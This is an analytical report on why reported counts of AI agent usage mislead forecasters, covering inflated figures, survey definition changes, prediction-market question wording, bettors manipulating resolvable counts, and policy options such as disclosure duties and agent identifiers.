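In the last row, real use grows by 60% in six months instead of 300%. The monthly growth rate is ln 1.6 / 6 = 0.078, so the 12.5-fold rise from 80,000 to a million takes ln 12.5 / 0.078, or about 32 months. A forecaster who trusted the reported count would expect a million agents in November, more than two years too early.

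The middle row shows that even steady inflation makes a forecast date wrong. If only a share s of reported usage is real, the correct date is later by log₂(1/s) doubling times, which is one doubling time when s is 50% and 3.3 when it is 10%.

Inflated figures give the right growth rate only if fake accounts stay a constant proportion of the total. A fixed number of fake accounts makes growth look too slow. If the count includes 60,000 fake accounts while real agents double from 40,000 to 80,000, the reported total rises from 100,000 to 140,000, or only 40%.

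The growth estimate is very sensitive to the two shares. If an investigator knew only that the real share of reported use was 40–60% in January and 15–25% in July, real use could have stayed flat at 60,000 or grown from 40,000 to 100,000. Estimating both shares by the same method helps, because a proportional bias that affects both equally cancels out of the growth ratio.

A change in inflation over time distorts growth estimates less when reported growth is very fast. Monthly downloads of the agent tools that Stein tracked rose from about 80,000 to 14 million in 13 months, a doubling every 1.7 months. If automated traffic had quadrupled the number of downloads per real installation over that time, the true doubling time would be 2.4 months. The confidence interval around Stein's fitted curve would not account for this error, because it only reflects how much the monthly totals scatter.

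### A floor and a ceiling

Few investigators know s well enough to use the formula, so a practical first step is to find a minimum, based on verified cases, and a maximum. For x402 payments on Base, Ling and colleagues' maximum for genuine spending is 108 times their minimum. That range is too wide to forecast a date from, but the maximum, which covers nine months, is still below the $24 million that the press reported for a single month.

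Surveys can also leave a range of possible adoption rates. In the Census Bureau's business survey at the end of 2025, about 18% of firms said they used AI, and Allen reports that another 10–11% said they did not know. Even if every firm answered honestly, the share of responding firms that used AI could be anywhere from about 18% to about 29%.

The reported count is a ceiling only for activity that the counter can detect. Amplifying's tracker relies on marks that agents leave in their work, so it treats all its counts of agent-written code as floors and calls some of them estimates. According to Amplifying's *OpenClaw*, such estimates can swing by 30 to 40% between measurement runs, so a rise of a third from one reading to the next may not reflect real growth. Amplifying has found no signal to count for OpenClaw itself, so it has no floor for one of the best-known agents.

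How fast the two bounds grow is often more useful than the gap between them. If verified cases and the reported count both double, the share of reported usage that is real has probably held steady. If verified cases rise by 50% while the reported count quadruples, the extra growth in the reported count is suspect. Verified cases can also rise because more operators go through verification, so the forecaster needs to know whether verification changed.

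### Breaks in definition or coverage

The best-documented break in the series came in November 2025, when the Census Bureau introduced a new AI question. The reported rate rose by 7.5 percentage points (159%) in manufacturing and by 10.6 points (47%) in professional services, so neither a single added constant nor a single multiplier would make the old figures comparable with the new ones in both sectors.

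Measuring growth separately before and after the wording change works much better. Under the old question, the share of firms using AI rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group. That is a doubling time of about 18 months. Under the new question, the doubling time has been about 21 months. The new wording nearly doubled the measured share but barely changed its growth rate, as the formula predicts for a one-off change in s.

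A working paper from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis found that firms' predictions of their AI use six months ahead were, on average, within 2 percentage points of actual use, though accuracy varied greatly across industries. But adoption under the old question rose by only about 1.6 points in a typical six months, so a forecast of no change would have done about as well.

Companies rarely announce breaks in their data, so a forecaster should check whether a new installer, default setting or detection rule appeared in the weeks before any jump, and whether unrelated products jumped at the same time.

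### Series that agree for the wrong reason

When several indicators rise together, it is tempting to treat them as confirming each other. They do so only if their errors have different causes. If n series each have an error of typical size σ, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the typical error of their average is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging four series cuts the error in half if their errors are unrelated, but by only 8% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. With that correlation, adding a hundred more series would barely help.

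Press attention is a common cause of correlated errors. Adela (2026), in *Star History Monthly Feb 2026*, reports that OpenClaw gained over 199,000 GitHub stars in ten weeks and drew two million visitors to its website in one week. Steinberger put the chart of its stars on the project's page, so the count became part of the publicity. Willison noted in mid-February that a Super Bowl advert for AI.com had more or less featured OpenClaw, although visitors to that site could only reserve a name. The same curiosity could have produced both the stars and the visits without anyone running an agent.

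*The Claw Market Map*, a post by the software vendor Manifest, lists 230,000 stars, 116,000 members of a chat community and a world tour of events, and concludes that a market is forming. These all measure interest. The post also mentions more than 112 startups built around OpenClaw whose revenue a third party had verified, some earning over $40,000 a month. Revenue is better evidence because people don't pay a monthly bill out of curiosity alone, though it is little help in estimating how many people use OpenClaw for free.

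Timing can help separate attention from use. A news story should raise stars and visits within days. If people come to rely on the software, its paid subscriptions and code contributions should keep rising after visits fall.

Publicity is less likely to inflate figures from a fixed panel, because no one can join it. Flagship Advisory Partners, a consultancy, reviewed 80 large American and European merchants around the start of 2026 and reviewed the same 80 again in August. No additional brands had declared support for payments by autonomous agents. The count covers what shops offer rather than what shoppers do, and it leaves out small shops. Still, any publicity for agent payments between the two reviews did not raise it.

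### Retained operators instead of new accounts

Suppose a service gains 10,000 accounts in January, 20,000 in February and 40,000 in March. Ninety days after joining, 2,000 of the January operators still give their agents work, as do 2,200 from February and 2,420 from March. New accounts double every month, but the number of operators who stay grows by 10% a month and at that rate would take more than seven months to double.

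The second series is the better basis for a forecast, but it lags, so the March figure isn't available until June. If real use were doubling every month, it would be eight times higher by then. Forecasters can use the share still active after one week as an early reading and correct it when the 90-day figure arrives.

Retention alone doesn't expose fake accounts, because a scheduled script can stay active indefinitely. The fictitious payers on Base stayed active far longer than the real customers. Forecasters first have to remove duplicates and linked accounts, as wash-trading filters do, and should base the test of activity on something that costs the operator money or that another person has to accept.

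### Wording a forecasting question

Forecasting sites ask questions that someone later resolves by declaring an answer and settling any bets. On prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Metaculus and Good Judgment Open collect forecasts without bets, and Manifold uses play money. Polymarket warns in *How are markets clarified* that a market's title only describes it and that the written rules determine how it resolves.

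A well-written forecasting question specifies its source, when the source will be checked, a fallback, and the cases that do not count. Kalshi's *TOPAI*, a contract on the best-ranked AI model, names the leaderboard, sets the check for 10 a.m. Eastern time, and excludes later revisions. Small differences in such rules can make similar contracts settle differently. DeFi Rate reports that Kalshi and Polymarket will settle their December 2026 contracts from the same leaderboard two hours apart, using different ranking columns and tie-breaks. A trader who took opposite sides on the two sites to lock in a profit could lose both bets.

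Polymarket's version also has a fallback if the leaderboard is down. The market waits for it to return, and if it never does, the answer is "Other". A Kalshi contract about cryptocurrency launches lists examples that would not count, such as a project that announces a token without releasing it.

Vague rules can cost traders money. *It's Not on the House*, by the law firm Steptoe, describes an ambiguous Kalshi contract that the exchange settled at the last traded price, paying 74 cents to one side and 26 cents to the other. One trader complained to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates these markets in the US.

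Published questions about AI adoption vary widely in quality:

- Good Judgment Open's *What will be the difference in the artificial intelligence (AI) model adoption* asked how far OpenAI would lead Anthropic among American businesses in April 2026. It named one source, the Ramp AI Index, and used the figure "as first reported", which rules out later revisions. It had no fallback in case Ramp changed its method or stopped publishing.
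- Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* copies a question from the Forecasting Research Institute. The answer will come from a future edition of a St. Louis Fed study or, failing that, a similar study chosen by a panel of experts. This is sensible for a question that has to last until 2030, but "similar" leaves a lot open. Davis et al. point to two surveys of firms' AI use that came out almost ten times apart because of their design.
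- Metaculus' *What percentage of businesses are using AI in five or more business*, a question about how widely companies will use AI by 2029, had an estimate of 63.5% from ten forecasters. The title doesn't say which businesses or whose count. The estimate looks bold beside the Census Bureau's 25% for any function in late 2026, and quite reasonable beside McKinsey's figure of nearly 90%.
- Manifold's *Web agents will go mainstream* takes its answer from whatever the Forbes writer Rob Toews later says about the prediction. Toews made the prediction, and "mainstream" has no number attached. Traders were therefore forecasting how generously an author would mark his own work.
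- Metaculus' *How many hours a week will coders report using GPT-X Codex type* (2021) tools depends on a 2026 Twitter poll by the economist Robin Hanson. Anyone with an account could vote in such a poll, and anyone with a preferred answer could recruit voters.

A badly chosen source can also make it impossible to get the right answer. Traders in Manifold's *Will opensource AI win through 2025* argued over whether to settle the market using the number of tokens OpenRouter processed. One pointed out that OpenRouter handled about 137 trillion tokens in 2025, while OpenAI's API averaged 8.6 trillion a day. At that rate, OpenAI's API would match OpenRouter's total for the year in about 16 days.

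The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, set a much firmer test in 2025. It predicted that a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from agentic checkout, and that spending on advertising to AI agents would reach $5 billion. *Will AI Agents Do Your Shopping?*, from the same publisher, specifies that the agent must complete the purchase, and this requirement determines whether the 5% threshold is met. The software company Salesforce attributed about 20% of global online holiday sales in 2025 to the influence of AI and agents, while eMarketer, a market research firm, expects AI platforms to account for 1.5% of online retail sales in 2026.

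The prediction was hard to check because no public tracker measures advertising to agents and "major retailer" has no definition. Retailers can also leave a low figure unreported or describe it vaguely enough that it seems high. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) graded the prediction a miss because neither half could be established. The closest evidence was a claim by the founder of Instinct, a personal agent, that it handled about $1 billion in transactions a year. A retailer with $100 billion in online sales would need five times that amount in sales through agents to reach 5%.

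Retailers' rules also lower the number. eMarketer reports that Shopify and Amazon have begun to resist outside agents and that Walmart has barred them from its checkout pages. Some agents will presumably shop on these sites anyway, and retailers will record them as people.

### When a bettor can move the number

In April 2026, someone seems to have warmed a weather sensor near Paris to win a bet. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that traders had staked about $1.4 million on the contracts, more than twice the usual volume on each. The French weather service examined the sensor and filed a complaint about tampering. NPR (2026) reports that online observers suspected a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer, and that the trader deleted the account after meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. Engadget's *Someone allegedly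 used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* reports no sign that Polymarket made anyone return winnings.

Nesbitt, who writes about software packages, describes how a bettor could bet on a high GitHub star count and buy the stars, or bet on a high download count and install the package in a loop. Manifold already runs a market on stars. Paying developers by such counts has led to spam packages on npm. In November 2025, Amazon researchers linked more than 150,000 of them, nearly 3% of the registry, to one reward scheme, tea.xyz.

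Suppose a contract pays $1 if an agent project has 20,000 stars on 31 March. The project is on course for 15,000 and the contract trades at 30 cents. At ten cents each, the missing 5,000 stars cost $500. A bettor with 1,000 contracts would pay $300 for them and collect $1,000, so the fraud makes $200 after paying for the stars. With N contracts bought at price p, and a cost C to move the number, it pays whenever

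N × (1 − p) > C

Here the break-even point is about 714 contracts, or a $214 stake. Exchanges restrict how much each trader can hold. Kalshi told its regulator that it keeps position limits low enough to reduce the threat of manipulation, and its contract on cryptocurrency launches sets a "position accountability level" of $25,000 per member. At 30 cents per contract, a winning stake of that size would gain about $58,000. A limit low enough to protect the star contract would leave few people interested in trading it.

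Bettors can raise counts such as stars much more easily than they can lower them, since they can't make strangers remove their stars. Forecasters should therefore put a slightly higher probability on "yes" when an easily inflated count is just short of the threshold and substantial money depends on it. The adjustment should be close to zero when the count is far from the threshold or the market is very small.

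Better settlement rules would help more than surveillance. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Publishes Enhanced Market Integrity Rules for US, DeFi Platforms* describes trade monitoring, suspensions and cancelled bets, which deal with traders after the event. A question-writer can instead count only the stars still present 90 days later, by which time GitHub may have removed many of the fakes. For downloads, the median of eight weeks is better than any single week. Codex's normal rate was about 6 million downloads a week, but one week of 130 million would have settled a bet on "more than 100 million weekly downloads" without anyone having to cheat.

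Some outcomes can be deliberately brought about, whatever counting method is used. Struct's *Moltbook AI agent sues a human by Feb 28* documents a market in which traders exchanged $663,000 on whether an agent associated with Moltbook would be named as plaintiff in an American lawsuit. A filing counted even if the court dismissed it. The rules excluded AI systems with no clear presence on Moltbook, but registering one there took a single message.

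A safer question about agents might be whether, in March 2028, at least 40% of 1,000 listed open-source projects will merge a pull request that an agent wrote and someone other than its author approved. The question would name a tracker, whose first published figure would settle it. If the tracker closed, a second named group would run the same published code, and if neither reported by June, the question would be void. Projects that changed owners after the list came out would not count. This question is narrower than "Will agents be widely used?", but nobody could determine the outcome with a $500 purchase.

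### Thresholds that a script could cross

Legislators face the same problem as question-writers when they base legal duties on a count. A law that applied to any platform with more than a million registered agents would have covered Moltbook within days of its launch, when it had about 17,000 owners on record. A competitor could push a small service over the threshold by registering agents with a script, and a large service could get back under it by deleting idle accounts.

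An alternative is to count paying operators and average the count over several months. The EU's Digital Services Act averages monthly users over several months for its 45 million threshold, so a burst of sign-ups in one week has little effect. But counting paying operators would miss free software such as OpenClaw, which has no paying operators and no company to count them, and which may pose the greatest risk.

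The best response to inflated figures is to use counts only to decide where to look. Duties can then depend on what an agent is able to do, such as move customers' money, however many copies exist. Stein's trial project with the UK's financial authorities took this approach by tracking the tools that let agents make transactions. Registered companies publish only 8,469 of the 177,436 tools in Stein's study, but their servers account for 45 million of the 78 million downloads, and Stein says the findings hold when the analysis is limited to these companies. Automated downloads can still inflate their counts, but a regulator can identify and contact them.

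### Disclosure duties

Governments could require large providers to report how many operators pay for agents, how many remain after 90 days and how many tasks the agents complete. Providers would object that these figures are trade secrets. They would also have an incentive to choose definitions that inflate the figures, and a regulator can't easily recount tasks on a company's own servers.

Confidential reports to a statistics agency would answer the first objection, since the agency could publish industry totals without naming any company. To answer the second, the rules could fix the definitions and require providers to report under both the old and new ones for a few months after any change. A named executive could sign each report and be held personally accountable for false figures. Developers who use two companies' agents would still be counted in both reports, and only a survey can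 measure that overlap.

### Official statistics

By late 2026 several governments were measuring AI use, but few of their figures counted agents separately. The Census Bureau asked American firms about AI every two weeks, and China published national token totals while still working on common metering rules. Stein used a classification of agent tools from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to separate tools that act from tools that only read. Stein also notes that some regulators monitor how much critical organisations depend on a few language models.

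Slowness is a weak objection to relying on official surveys, because a survey every two weeks is fast enough for a quantity that takes a year and a half or more to double. The objection that their questions go out of date is fair, as the break of November 2025 showed. That is another reason to ask what the software did, since a question about sending a payment would go out of date more slowly than one about "agents".

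A more serious problem would arise if governments used the statistics to decide who gets money. If firms could get a subsidy by reporting that they use agents, many would report it, and random sampling would not prevent this. Governments would do best to keep the survey separate from any grant, tax break or penalty.

### Agent identifiers

Counting agents would be much easier if each had an identifier, a credential that shows a website or bank which agent it is dealing with and who is responsible for it. But weak identifiers can fail badly, as Tran (2026) describes in *Lessons from Moltbook*. Anyone holding one of Moltbook's exposed credentials could post as that agent or change what it had written, so even an account that began as a real agent might have been hijacked.

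Theft is only one objection to requiring identifiers for AI agents. Criminals will not register, a secret shared by every copy of an open-source agent won't stay secret, and an identifier that follows a person's agent everywhere would let companies and governments track that person. These are good reasons not to require identifiers for reading a web page, but they are weaker for opening a bank account, where customers already have to prove who they are. The agent's operator could hold the credential and replace it quickly if someone stole it, and only the bank would need to know the operator's name.

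Such a scheme would count operators who act in regulated settings, but it would give only a minimum count of other operators. As with signed web requests, early growth in the count would mostly reflect operators joining the scheme.

Payments may produce a usable count sooner. The State of AI Report's open forecasts for 2027 include a Visa or Mastercard rule on who is liable for purchases made by agents, and an American state law requiring businesses to accept cancellations and claims from consumers' agents. A liability rule would probably require card networks to mark purchases made by agents, and faking a mark would take a real card and a real purchase.
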